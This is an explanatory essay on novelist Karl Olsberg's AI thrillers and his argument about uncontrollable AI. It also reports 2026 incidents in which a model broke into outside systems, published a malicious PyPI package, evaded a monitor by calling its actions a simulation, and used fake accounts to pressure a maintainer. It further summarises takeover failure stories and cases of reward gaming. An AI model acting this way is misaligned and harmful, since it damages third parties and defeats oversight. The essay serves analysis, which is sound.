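# Karl Olsberg's novels and public warnings about uncontrollable AI

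## Who is Karl Olsberg, and how does AI get out of control in his novels?

Karl Olsberg is the pseudonym of Karl von Wendt, a German novelist and entrepreneur with a doctorate on artificial intelligence (AI). He has written thrillers about AI since 2007 and now also warns, in essays and interviews, that an AI beyond human control is a real danger. He signs the essays as von Wendt. His first novel, *Das System* ("The System"), was a bestseller in Germany. He considers *Virtua*, from 2023, probably his most realistic book on the subject. In both novels an AI escapes human control, but it does so in quite different ways. In the years between them, Olsberg came to think that something like this could really happen.

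### From expert systems to thrillers

Olsberg, a native of Bielefeld, turned to fiction in his mid-forties. He writes on his English-language website that he began working on AI in the 1980s and wrote his thesis on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules set by human specialists. He received his doctorate in 1988, according to Heil and von Wendt's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?", 2024), Reinhard Heil's interview with him for a German journal of technology assessment. He then worked as a management consultant and as a manager at a television station, and founded several companies, according to the author biography on Loewe Verlag's *Infernia* page. The business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* named one of them "Start-up of the Year 2000", according to AbeBooks' *Karl Olsberg* page. Another, Papego, makes an app for continuing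 a printed book on a mobile device.

Olsberg has published more than 50 books. Many are for children, including a series of novels set in the computer game Minecraft. He first published the series himself, and it reached second place on Amazon's bestseller list.

Olsberg's doctoral thesis on expert systems does not especially prepare him to judge today's chatbots. Expert systems ran on rules that people wrote by hand, whereas chatbots learn from enormous quantities of text. His website emphasizes that he has followed the field for almost forty years. He was more modest in *VIRTUA*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, where he told a reader that he was not much of an expert. Both descriptions seem fair, as he is a well-informed outsider.

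### *Das System* and the books that followed

Mark Helius, the hero of *Das System*, heads a rising software company. He finds two of his employees dead and concludes that something murderous is happening on the internet. Computers fail and chaos breaks out around the world. The blurb on BookBeat's *Das System* page suggests that the cause is either cyberterrorists or a data network that has developed a life of its own. According to the audiobook description on OverDrive's *Das System (Lesung)* page, Helius himself is strongly suspected of murder, while what began as a harmless system error grows into a threat that nobody can stop.

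The blurbs for Olsberg's 2007 thriller do not reveal the culprit. He later described the book on LessWrong as a novel about an out-of-control AI, which suggests that the terrorists are a false trail. In the blurbs, the disaster starts with a technical fault and spreads through machines, and people notice it because the machines stop working and other people die. The blurbs focus on these effects and mention no goal that the AI might be pursuing.

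Olsberg's first novel went straight onto the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the bookseller Fishpond's author biography mentions a nomination for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize, a German science fiction award. The publisher promoted the book as an oppressively realistic picture of how fast the technical world could collapse. But in 2023 Olsberg called it highly speculative science fiction and wrote that at the time he "had no idea how an AI could really get out of control". He added that reality had since come uncomfortably close to the scenarios in his books.

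For some years after that, his novels were less about machines that get out of control than about people who cannot tell whether their world is real. The biography on the *Karl Olsberg* page of ilb, the international literature festival in Berlin, names *Rafael 2.0* (2011), *Delete* (2013), *Mirror* (2016) and *Boy in a White Room* (2017) as typical of his interest in data networks, virtual realities and self-learning programs. *Delete* is a police novel in which players of an online game stop mid-game, make a strange remark and then vanish from both the game and their ordinary lives. A reader reviewing it on LibraryThing's *Karl Olsberg* page links the plot to the idea that our universe might be a simulation, and found that this suspicion never quite goes away, even at the end.

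*Boy in a White Room*, which was nominated for the German Youth Literature Prize in 2018, takes the same doubt further. A fifteen-year-old wakes up in an empty white cube without doors, windows or memories. A computer voice, Alice, obeys a few commands such as "show me" and "open", but is not authorised to tell him who he is or why he is there. Through Alice he gets onto the internet and pieces together a story about an abduction and a severe injury, which he cannot independently check. Alice is, if anything, too obedient rather than out of control. The boy, Manuel, is being used by a man called Jaspers, who has built a virtual copy of Tolkien's Middle-earth because he hopes to be immortal there. *Publishers Weekly*, in a review quoted by Fishpond, called the book a pensive tale about AI, free will and personhood. The novel is also relevant to Olsberg's later work, because someone who knows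 the world only through a machine is at the mercy of whoever, or whatever, runs it.

In *Infernia* (2023), a more recent novel for young readers, the AI may be the victim. Lieutenant Jero Kramer, a computer-controlled character in a video game, blames himself for the loss of two of his men in a war against demons and suffers badly. Fifteen-year-old Emma wonders whether he can really feel anything and, if so, whether every such game is a crime. When Kramer suddenly disappears from the game, she starts an online campaign for its characters and discovers a secret about what the company, Infernal Games, intends to do with its artificial soldiers.

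In *Ein Fehler im System* ("An Error in the System"), the last volume of Olsberg's *Neopolis* trilogy, the AI Pandora takes the side of the oppressed. Neopolis is a glittering city with a ruthless elite and a desperately poor underclass, and only a reset of its system seems able to bring justice. According to the blurb on Schweitzer Online's *Neopolis* page, a gamer named Nick doubts whether anyone can trust Pandora, and the reset might just as well cement the elite's power. Nick also knows that Keaton, one of the city's shareholders, will do anything to keep his power, and the rebels have few scruples either. Author Wars, a bibliographic site, dates the volume to 2024, after Olsberg had begun to warn about AI in earnest. Pandora is a more awkward case than a hostile machine because a decent person might share her aims, and the people of Neopolis have to decide how far to trust her on that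 basis when they cannot look inside her.

### The change of mind in 2022

In 2022 Olsberg took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers work in teams on AI safety projects. Afterwards he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner than he had before. AGI means an AI at least as capable as a human in most intellectual domains. He told Heil in the 2024 interview that the critical phase might begin within the decade, but he added that he could be wrong and that nobody can know how much time is left.

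Beyond accidents and lost jobs, Olsberg worries about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's future. An AI might cause such a catastrophe without malice because of what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that include everything humans care about and making sure it pursues them. Olsberg told Heil that Goethe had captured this problem in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem in which an apprentice orders an enchanted broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The broom does what the apprentice asked, but his order left out something he would have thought too obvious to mention. According to Olsberg, nobody yet knows how to write an order for a powerful AI that has no such gap.

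This is the background of *Virtua*, which he announced on LessWrong on 12 January 2023 under the name von Wendt. None of it appears in the blurbs of *Das System*.

### *Virtua*

Daniel, a psychologist, gets an unexpected job offer from the Berlin subsidiary of Mental Systems, one of the world's leading technology companies. Everyone is friendly, but the pressure is enormous because the company is in a global race to build the first AGI and seems to be ahead with its AI, Virtua. Some of the staff are uneasy about how fast Virtua is improving and how much management trusts it. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the head of the AI safety team goes missing, and Daniel tries to find out what really happened.

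Competition causes much of the harm. A reader called blf, commenting on the LessWrong post, especially liked how it pushes the project lead to cut back on safety bit by bit. This can happen without anyone being wicked or stupid, because each cut looks defensible to a manager who believes a rival will get there first. A manager who refuses may only let someone more careless get ahead.

Virtua can also get out of control by manipulating people's feelings. In a side plot, a man called Jerry chats with Juna, who is really Virtua, apparently through a service named Unlife!. Olsberg said that this emotional manipulation plays an important role in the novel. At about the time he announced the book, another LessWrong user, blaked, published an account of how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, had "hacked his mind". Olsberg pointed readers to it twice and wrote that it described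 much the same thing as Jerry's story, except that it had already happened. The account supports the novel's premise that a chatbot can gain emotional influence over an adult who knows perfectly well that it is a chatbot. But one man's report of his own feelings is not evidence that an AI would use that influence to further a plan, as Virtua does.

Olsberg told Heil in the interview that an AI might become impossible to stop because it is more intelligent than we are, or because it has spread through our technical infrastructure like a virus and we can no longer remove it. *Virtua* and *Das System* fit these two cases fairly well. *Das System*, judging from its blurbs, is close to the second. *Virtua* is about an AI that is in some respects cleverer than the people around it and manipulates them, which Olsberg said was the problem that worried him most.

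AI gets out of control differently in the two novels, so they warn about different things. In *Das System* the world notices at once that something is wrong, and the hero has to find the cause. A reader might conclude that networks need better security. In *Virtua* the dangerous system is the company's great success, pleasant to talk to and apparently under control, and the managers could still have slowed down. This makes the reader consider whether anyone should build such an AI under competitive pressure at all, which is what Olsberg wants.

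The German edition, a 379-page paperback from Aufbau according to Author Wars, is subtitled *KI – Kontrolle ist Illusion* ("AI: control is an illusion"), and Olsberg outlines his view of the real problem in an extensive afterword. He translated the novel into English himself, offered the draft to LessWrong readers in exchange for comments, and published the final version through Amazon on 25 May 2023.

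Olsberg's statements about the purpose of the book differ somewhat. On his website, he describes *Virtua* as both an entertaining read and a serious warning. He told Heil that it was primarily a novel meant to entertain, that it did not predict the future, and that he would not regard it as educational material. He hoped it might make people think and lead one or two of them to find out more. When Heil called him an activist, he rejected the label and said he saw himself as someone who informs the public. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the novel is seen as a way to attract readers and the afterword as the part that informs them.

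### What the first readers objected to

Readers on LessWrong liked the book, but several found faults in it. The one Olsberg conceded most readily was a plot hole. Jerry talks to Juna before Mental Systems is supposed to have launched her publicly, so a reader called blf wondered whether Virtua already had some limited connection to the outside world. Another reader, mesaoptimizer, asked why, if Virtua could reach Unlife!, she didn't find a cleverer way onto the internet, such as talking an employee into helping her, and store a copy of herself there.

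Olsberg admitted to blf that he had not thought it through while writing and that one could call it a logical flaw. Someone else had already pointed it out, and he had since come up with an explanation that he meant to include in a revised version. The flaw matters because the whole novel depends on when an AI stops being confined. If Virtua has an open channel to the outside, it has in a sense escaped before the story begins, and the drama inside the company comes too late to matter. The oversight may even count slightly in Olsberg's favour, because if a careful author can miss this, the staff of a real company in a hurry could miss it too.

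The other dispute was about the novel's pessimism. A user called quetzal_rainbow enjoyed the book but thought it unwise from a teaching standpoint to have the most reasonable characters say that alignment is unsolvable. Olsberg replied that the pessimism was deliberate. He was deeply sceptical that anyone could make an uncontrollable AI (roughly, one that gets around human attempts to correct or stop it) provably beneficial, even in theory, and he wanted those who build AGI and say they can make it safe to bear the burden of proof. quetzal_rainbow objected that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about alignment, says that alignment is incredibly hard but not that it is impossible.

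Olsberg conceded that he was not claiming alignment was impossible, and that a character's opinion is not necessarily the author's. He still thought it far easier, at least in the short term, to avoid a catastrophe by not building an uncontrollable AI than by solving alignment. When a third user, the gears to ascension, suggested adding a prominent note saying that things were less hopeless than the novel implied, Olsberg pointed to the epilogue, where he gives his own view. He wrote that the novel is a warning about where the present course might lead, and that he hopes humanity will refrain from doing stupid things.

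quetzal_rainbow has the better of this exchange, at least as far as the novel goes. Readers remember what the sensible characters say, and "nobody can solve this" can as easily produce resignation as caution. Olsberg's answer works only for someone who draws the second conclusion, that one can still decline to build the thing, and it is risky to leave that to an epilogue.

Mesaoptimizer's long comment is the most useful guide to whom the book might persuade. Mesaoptimizer was delighted by the density of AI safety ideas and by how casually Olsberg introduces them, though the side plot with Jerry seemed out of place and a single named character represented all of alignment research. Mesaoptimizer would recommend *Virtua* to people who are curious about AI safety but not yet ready for the technical literature. Mesaoptimizer had earlier tried *Clippy*, a short story about an AI takeover, but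 everyone skimmed a little of it and gave up. Mesaoptimizer most wanted to reach skilled engineers who believed that alignment required only training a model on human ratings of its answers, but the novel was not technical enough for them.

These comments come from a few people on a forum where worry about AI is normal. One of them, who used the name Perhaps, reported that the novel had reignited old fears. We can't infer from these comments how the novel affects casual readers.

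### Does science fiction help?

Olsberg thinks that science fiction writers like him may make it harder to think clearly about the future. In another LessWrong discussion, about why people outside the field find the danger of AI so hard to believe, he suggested that people consider something less likely to become real when it is a common subject of science fiction. The person he was talking to thought nearly the opposite, that people do take their picture of the future from science fiction. In that person's view the picture is wrong, because it is full of human-level AIs that walk around while humans remain comfortably in charge.

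Olsberg agreed that this happens too, and he attributed it to the needs of storytelling. A lonely hero always destroys the AI in the end or puts it back in its box, and he thought nothing would be more boring than a novel in which the AI kills everyone and wins. He thought both effects could occur together, so that people imagine the wrong future and don't take even that one seriously.

Neither of them offered evidence beyond their own conversations, and the two explanations call for different remedies. If a danger seems unreal simply because it appears in fiction, another AI thriller does harm however it ends, and Olsberg would do better to stick to essays. If the problem is the comfortable ending, a thriller with an uncomfortable one might help. With *Virtua*, Olsberg seems to be trying the second approach. Mesaoptimizer found the ending rather depressing and right for the story, and quetzal_rainbow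 called the book dark. It does not seem to have been boring, either, since a reader called Perhaps, who had put the odds at about 60 to 40 in favour of the opposite outcome, was surprised by the ending.

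## What does he mean by "uncontrollable AI", and does the argument hold?

In 2022 Olsberg proposed that people who warn about AI should talk about "uncontrollable AI" instead of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any human). He argued that the older terms are easy to dismiss because they remind people of science fiction, and that they are vague enough for two people to mean quite different things by them without noticing. They also compare AI with the human mind, which suggests there is nothing to fear until a machine is smarter than us. Someone who thinks machines can never be conscious may conclude that AGI is impossible and stop worrying. Leading labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI are committed to building AGI and will fiercely oppose anyone who wants to ban it, but few developers would defend building something uncontrollable.

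The new term doesn't remove the conflict with the labs, because a lab can agree that uncontrollable AI would be bad and still build AGI, expecting to control it. Olsberg's point about the human mind matters more, because it separates the danger of an AI from its general intelligence. A LessWrong reader told him that most people outside the field find AI scary anyway, but find the idea of an AI rapidly making itself superhuman unconvincing or silly. Olsberg's argument doesn't need that idea, at least at the start.

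### The game of dominance

Olsberg uses "uncontrollable AI" to mean an AI that can counter or get around nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its actions. He also wrote "most" measures in 2022, and said all measures in the 2024 interview (Heil and von Wendt). An AI that gets around most safeguards may still stop when someone cuts the power, in which case it is not uncontrollable in the strictest sense. "Nearly all" seems the most useful version, provided that people would not use the few remaining measures in time.

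He describes the conflict as a "game of dominance", in which an AI and humans each try to force their decision on the other, with no rules limiting what either may do. The AI has an internal model of the world and a goal, which for Olsberg is a way of ranking possible states of the world. It compares the present state with the one it ranks highest and plans actions to get from one to the other. Then it acts, by controlling machines or influencing people, measures the results and adjusts the plan. At some point people notice that they don't want to end up where the AI is heading, and they try to correct its decision or block its actions, in the simplest case by switching it off. The AI wins if it can prevent or get around this and still reach the state it was aiming for.

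Olsberg uses "goal" in a fairly narrow sense. An animal that flees by reflex when it sees a fox has no goal in this sense, but a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure the fox away from its young has one if it foresees what the fox will do.

He argues that an AI could win this game without being smarter than humans in every respect, because it needs only the skills the game requires. Computers already decide faster, remember more and have access to more data than humans. The ability to manipulate people would be especially useful, while moving around or handling tools might hardly matter. He told Heil that such an AI might be unable to fry an egg and still get people to do whatever served its goal, as a dictator does. By contrast, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any human, but he sees no danger that it will ever become uncontrollable, because it is a specialised system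 that makes no long-term plans.

### Do instrumental goals follow "automatically"?

An AI that plays this game well must take itself into account. Olsberg calls an AI's recognition that it is part of its own plan "strategic awareness", a term he borrows from Joseph Carlsmith, who has written on whether AI will seek power. The term does not imply that the AI is conscious.

Olsberg argues that strategic awareness leads an AI to four instrumental goals, which are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal. The AI must avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. It must prevent changes to its goal, because after a change it would pursue something else. It will seek power, which helps with nearly everything, and it will try to improve itself for the same reason. In 2022 he wrote that strategic awareness "automatically" leads to these goals. He was slightly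 more careful in the interview with Heil, saying that a conflict of interest arises "nahezu zwingend" (almost inevitably).

"Automatically" is too strong. A planner that pursues only its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but the reason may be weak. The task may end in an hour, or resistance may be risky enough to lower the chance of success. The goal may also include stopping when told to, in which case stopping is not a failure. Olsberg would probably reply that nobody knows how to write such a goal without gaps. That is fair, but it means the instrumental goals are dangerous only if alignment has already failed, so they are not an independent reason to expect that failure.

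Today's systems fit his description only loosely. Developers train a neural network to predict text and then reward some of its answers and actions over others, rather than programming in a ranking of world states. Whatever the system pursues results from that training, and it may have no single goal to defend. However, training can reward it for finishing a task despite obstacles, and a system with that habit might resist an interruption without reasoning about its own survival.

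Olsberg recognized part of this in 2023, when he wrote that a language model by default only ranks possible outputs by how likely a human would be to write them, which seems harmless. He expected trouble when somebody uses the model for a more dangerous goal or builds it into a system that acts in the world. So it seems plausible that systems that plan over long periods tend to pursue the four instrumental goals, though how strongly depends on their training.

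### The four hypotheses

Olsberg based his main 2022 argument, written for politicians and for scientists outside the field, on four hypotheses. The first is that **certain kinds of AI are uncontrollable**, which he supports with the game of dominance. This hypothesis is partly true by definition, since he calls an AI uncontrollable if it keeps winning the game. One can dispute whether anybody could build such an AI, a question he addresses in the fourth hypothesis.

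According to the second, **an uncontrollable AI pursuing the wrong goal poses an existential risk to humanity**. An AI that repeatedly wins and seeks power would sooner or later control all important resources on Earth, much as humans do now after wiping out many other species. A common reply is that a very intelligent machine would know what is right. Olsberg answers with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. How much that thesis proves is disputed. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns all accessible matter into paperclips. Olsberg told Heil that this example is deliberately exaggerated.

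Olsberg's own example is an AI whose goal does not include the Earth's temperature. More computing power helps with almost any goal, so the AI keeps building computers. In the extreme case, it builds vast server farms all over the world and the planet heats up rapidly. The AI ignores the warming when it compares its plans, so it has no reason to stop at a level that people can survive. We could add temperature to the goal, but we may still be leaving out something just as important. Olsberg pointed out that at the beginning of industrialisation nobody knew how important carbon dioxide was, so a person writing the goal then would have left it out.

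Olsberg gives a real but small example of an incomplete goal. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race in the game *CoastRunners* steered in endless circles instead, because that earned more bonus points. He also compares AI to the carbon industry, where companies maximise profit and treat environmental protection as a cost. When governments try to regulate them, they lobby or move production abroad, which he regards as their version of the game of dominance.

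The boat is good evidence that people leave things out of goals, but its designers could look at the result and change the scoring. In the climate example, nobody manages to stop the AI while it covers the planet with computers. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from the assumption that the AI is uncontrollable, and the forgotten variable only determines what kind of damage it does.

The hypotheses support a loss of control better than they support extinction. Olsberg wrote that in the best case humans would no longer control their fate, and that whether they die out depends on the AI's goal. To cause extinction, the AI would have to defeat everyone who might stop it, and keep doing so while it made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI could fit his definition by outwitting its owner and spreading across the internet, yet leave humans in control of most of their affairs. But a permanent loss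 of control over everything important would arguably count as an existential risk even if everyone survived, so his use of the term is justified.

The third hypothesis is that **it is unclear how to formulate the goal of an uncontrollable AI so that one can rule out an existential risk with sufficient probability**. Olsberg gives several reasons besides the variables we don't know about. The makers of a neural network often can't tell why it makes a particular decision. Training data never fully match reality, and an AI that behaves well in training may pursue a different goal outside it. Human values also change. Most people accepted slavery for much of history, and an AI that resists changes to its goal would keep the values of the year it was launched.

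In the interview, he compared the problem to building a house. It is hard to tell a builder exactly what you want, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and some defects appear only years later. He said all this is worse with AI because we understand it less than we understand people and can't take it to court.

He considers two possible solutions. One is to have the AI adapt its goals to the decisions people actually make, which he finds too vague to implement reliably. The other is to make it ask for human approval. That would make it controllable by definition, but people tend to approve decisions they don't understand. If they checked everything properly, the AI would be no faster than its supervisors, and it might still deceive them.

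This is the best supported of the four hypotheses, partly because it is modest. Still, Olsberg's argument requires a goal that is right for all time only because he assumes nobody can correct it later. A flawed goal may do harm, but people can fix it as long as they can retrain the system.

The fourth hypothesis is that **an uncontrollable AI may be technically possible before 2040**. Olsberg recalled a prediction in a May 2014 magazine article that computers would not play Go at human level for years. Less than two years later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. The computing power used to train leading AIs grew about a billionfold between 2010 and 2022. In surveys, experts on average expected AGI around the middle of the century and put the chance of it before 2040 at roughly 25%, though some thought it might come within ten years and others thought it would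 never come. Olsberg thought 25% was probably a lower bound for uncontrollable AI, which doesn't need all the abilities of an AGI.

That doesn't follow. An AI might become uncontrollable before it is an AGI, but an AGI might also remain under control, since matching one human is not enough to defeat humanity. The estimate for AGI is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound for uncontrollable AI.

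Olsberg's argument doesn't really depend on the exact number. He argues, as a risk manager would, that relying on having plenty of time is irresponsible when a mistake could be final. If, for illustration, the chance of an uncontrollable AI before 2040 were 25% and one in ten such AIs led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be 2.5%, which no one would accept from a power station. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is bad enough, so one first has to show that the danger is plausible. His first demand is for a research project to confirm or refute the hypotheses, which is cheap enough that a sceptic could agree to it.

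### What a review of 81 papers found

A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examines whether such dangers are plausible. Heil is also Olsberg's interviewer. In September 2024 the three searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 contributions, removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 after checking the abstracts, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after closer reading. At least two of them read each of the 81. The sample could not include Olsberg's forum essays, so the review tests the kind of argument he makes rather than his own version of it.

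Many of the papers treated AI as a rival that has to outdo humans, and a considerable share connected the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar states. Bareis and colleagues complain that the papers tend to assume such states without showing how a machine could attain them. AGI remained ill-defined. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common, and the reviewers thought they made speculation look precise. One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost no papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, server farms and politics. The reviewers conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority. They concede that critics seem to publish outside the two databases, so the sample may not include all scientific views.

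The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to Olsberg, who excluded consciousness from his argument. He had also complained in 2022 that AGI was a vague term that took the human mind as its measure. But he is vulnerable to the reviewers' objection to inferring general ability from success at narrow tests, because he moves from chess and Go to a "game of dominance" that he describes as similar, only far more complex. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero could teach itself by playing repeatedly from the start, but an AI can't practise defeating humanity that way.

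The objection to probabilities partly applies to him. He took the 25% figure from surveys, but he emphasised how widely the experts disagreed and used the number mainly to argue that nobody could rule out the danger.

A bigger problem is that he leaves out the material conditions. In the climate example, server farms spread across the world, but he doesn't explain who supplies the chips or connects the farms to the grid. He mentioned that the growth of computing power had slowed, but then hoped for better graphics chips and quantum computers. His comparison with the carbon industry is stronger. The reviewers name a paper that likens uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism as one of the few that don't neglect economic power.

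Olsberg has a decent reply to the point about server farms. In 2023 he suggested that the easiest way for an AI to win might be to hide that it is playing. It would do what people expect, and they would willingly hand over decisions and resources, including chips and electricity, because it was useful. He could add that a shortage of either would affect when an uncontrollable AI arrives, not whether it can exist. Neither reply proves that the danger is real. The review shows that most of these papers failed to make their case, but it doesn't prove that there is no danger.

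### Have the agents of 2026 become uncontrollable?

In early 2024 Olsberg told Heil that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. That is out of date, as models now carry out long tasks on their own. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish its limits. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

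A better test of Olsberg's definition came in September 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents. In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

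Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to buy one using credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with. When that failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

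Much of this resembles the first half of Olsberg's game. The model had a goal and a plan, and when something blocked the plan it found another way. It tried to acquire money, accounts and access, although nobody had told it to. But nobody intervened while it was running, so it never faced humans trying to stop it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. When researchers replayed parts of the run with altered evidence, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. A research model in another incident stopped by itself when it realised its mistake, though in most replays it carried on. These models do not meet Olsberg's definition of uncontrollable AI.

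Some of the follow-up tests are less reassuring. Anthropic checked how an automatic filter used in its coding product would have responded, and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of replays, the model often tried to get around the blocks. Its attempts were simple, and Anthropic expects the filter would mostly have stopped it.

A separate monitor, which reads records of the model's work afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. So the model got past a safeguard, apparently without trying to. Olsberg's picture of two opponents tends to hide this possibility.

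In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both later models. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the simulation is, and it is judging its own products. Still, developers could apparently change the behaviour in later models, and no earlier model prevented them. This is some evidence that systems of this kind don't automatically resist changes to their goals.

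Another case comes closer to the manipulation that worries Olsberg most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that this caused no real-world harm. The model was trying to deceive an outsider to complete its task, which is very different from manipulating the people in charge of it so that they can't switch it off. But it did use social pressure, and it didn't have to be superintelligent to do so.

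The absence of an uncontrollable AI so far is also weak evidence about the next few years. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their review for METR was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Olsberg expects those limits to disappear.

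## How does he answer people who think AI will stay under control?

Many people who expect AI to stay under control trust its builders to be sensible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Olsberg's most vivid answer is a pair of failure stories, short, detailed fictional accounts of how AI development could end in catastrophe. He wrote them at AI Safety Camp with Sofia Bharadia and four others, and posted them on LessWrong in June 2023.

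In *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, a group of open-source developers thinks most talk of AI doom is fear-mongering. They test a self-improving program briefly, connect it to a network of other programs and check on it only occasionally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, commented that the best AGIs would always be in the big labs. Olsberg agreed that the scenario was not the most likely one and promised that the next would be more mainstream.

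### MegaAI and its perfect assistant

The next story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, is set in 2026. A leading company, MegaAI, has developed Friendlyface, an assistant that advises people on their careers, marriages and leaking taps, and asks before it does anything. Testers love it. The safety team can't find anything wrong with it, but points out that an AI with a hidden goal would also behave well until its release. The team declares the system unsafe and asks for more time.

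Then the managers hear that a competitor is planning a similar product, and a free open-source assistant becomes popular, so they want to launch at once. After a heated meeting, the safety team gets four weeks to prove that Friendlyface is deceiving everyone. The company will cancel the launch only if the team succeeds.

This compromise is the decisive mistake, because it reverses the burden of proof. The team works through weekends and finds nothing conclusive, which now counts as permission to proceed. The team's leader resigns and warns the public, and a lawsuit fails because MegaAI has obeyed every consumer protection law. When the competitor's assistant flops, MegaAI brings its own public launch forward.

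After that, people give up control in small steps. The new head of the safety team asks the board for an emergency meeting, but only two managers turn up, and the company fires him the next day. The chief financial officer admits she sends emails Friendlyface has written without always knowing who they are going to. Government officials are worried but would rather have such power in the United States than in China. MegaAI's management says it favours democratic oversight but objects to every concrete proposal for it. A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads.

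The story works quite well as an answer to LeCun, since nobody at MegaAI is especially stupid. But the safety team wants a guarantee of absolute safety, which no company could give, and the writers never say what evidence would have been enough. If good behaviour might always be a trick, more weeks of the same tests would not have helped. The writers openly assume that language models can grow into AGI without major obstacles and that neither regulation nor a pause interferes. They did not mean the story as a prediction, although they believed that such a course of events would end in human extinction.

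As in the story, companies in the real 2026 compete fiercely, and their models carry out long tasks with real tools. But no company has pushed its rivals aside as MegaAI does, and the models' failures have been much easier to see. Friendlyface asks permission and behaves perfectly because it knows it is being tested. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved while treating the real internet as a simulation, which is almost the reverse of what the writers feared. That is also alarming, but it gave the developer something to investigate and correct, which MegaAI's safety team never had. The story's takeover runs into 2027, so its timing could still be right.

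### Who won the Munk Debate?

Olsberg hoped that stories could move public opinion, and he soon had a chance to see how the arguments did without them. On 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate in Canada, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. Olsberg expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. They did not, and he discussed the result in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

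Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the claim and 33% did not, and 92% said they might change their minds. Olsberg first reported a final result of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later published 64% to 36%. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so people voted by email afterwards, and nobody knows how many did.

Olsberg admitted that he was heavily biased and called his explanation highly speculative. He suggested that LeCun, who accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be risky, seemed moderate because Mitchell dismissed the danger entirely. Both also used familiar arguments, such as that people have always feared new technology. Olsberg concluded that his side should address such rules of thumb directly, and that it might do better by pairing a moderate speaker with a more extreme one.

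Both sides may have been equally persuasive, even though the majority shrank. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Olsberg also posted his analysis, Robert Wiblin pointed out that the majority in a debate has more people who can switch sides. If one person in ten on each side switches, 67% falls to about 64%, which is the official result.

Olsberg still thought his side had done badly. He replied that if you tell people the building is on fire and a few more of them decide to stay, you have lost the debate. But the analogy assumes there is a fire, which was the question being debated.

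A sceptic on the same forum also objected to Olsberg's complaint about rules of thumb, saying that Tegmark had used one too when he described how weapons progressed from sticks to bombs. Olsberg answered that Tegmark was only preparing the audience for an argument, whereas Mitchell had built her case on past false alarms. The sceptic preferred to treat all of it as evidence, some of it weak, and thought that only research on what AI can and can't do would settle the matter. That seems right, but nobody on stage discussed such research in detail.

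In an argument with another reader, Olsberg said he had no specific figure for the risk but thought it was "certainly above 1%" and therefore worth worrying about. LeCun had compared the danger to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Olsberg's estimate is at least a million times higher, but he gave no calculation or time period, so it is best read as a claim that the risk is too big to ignore.

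### Does a clever machine want to dominate?

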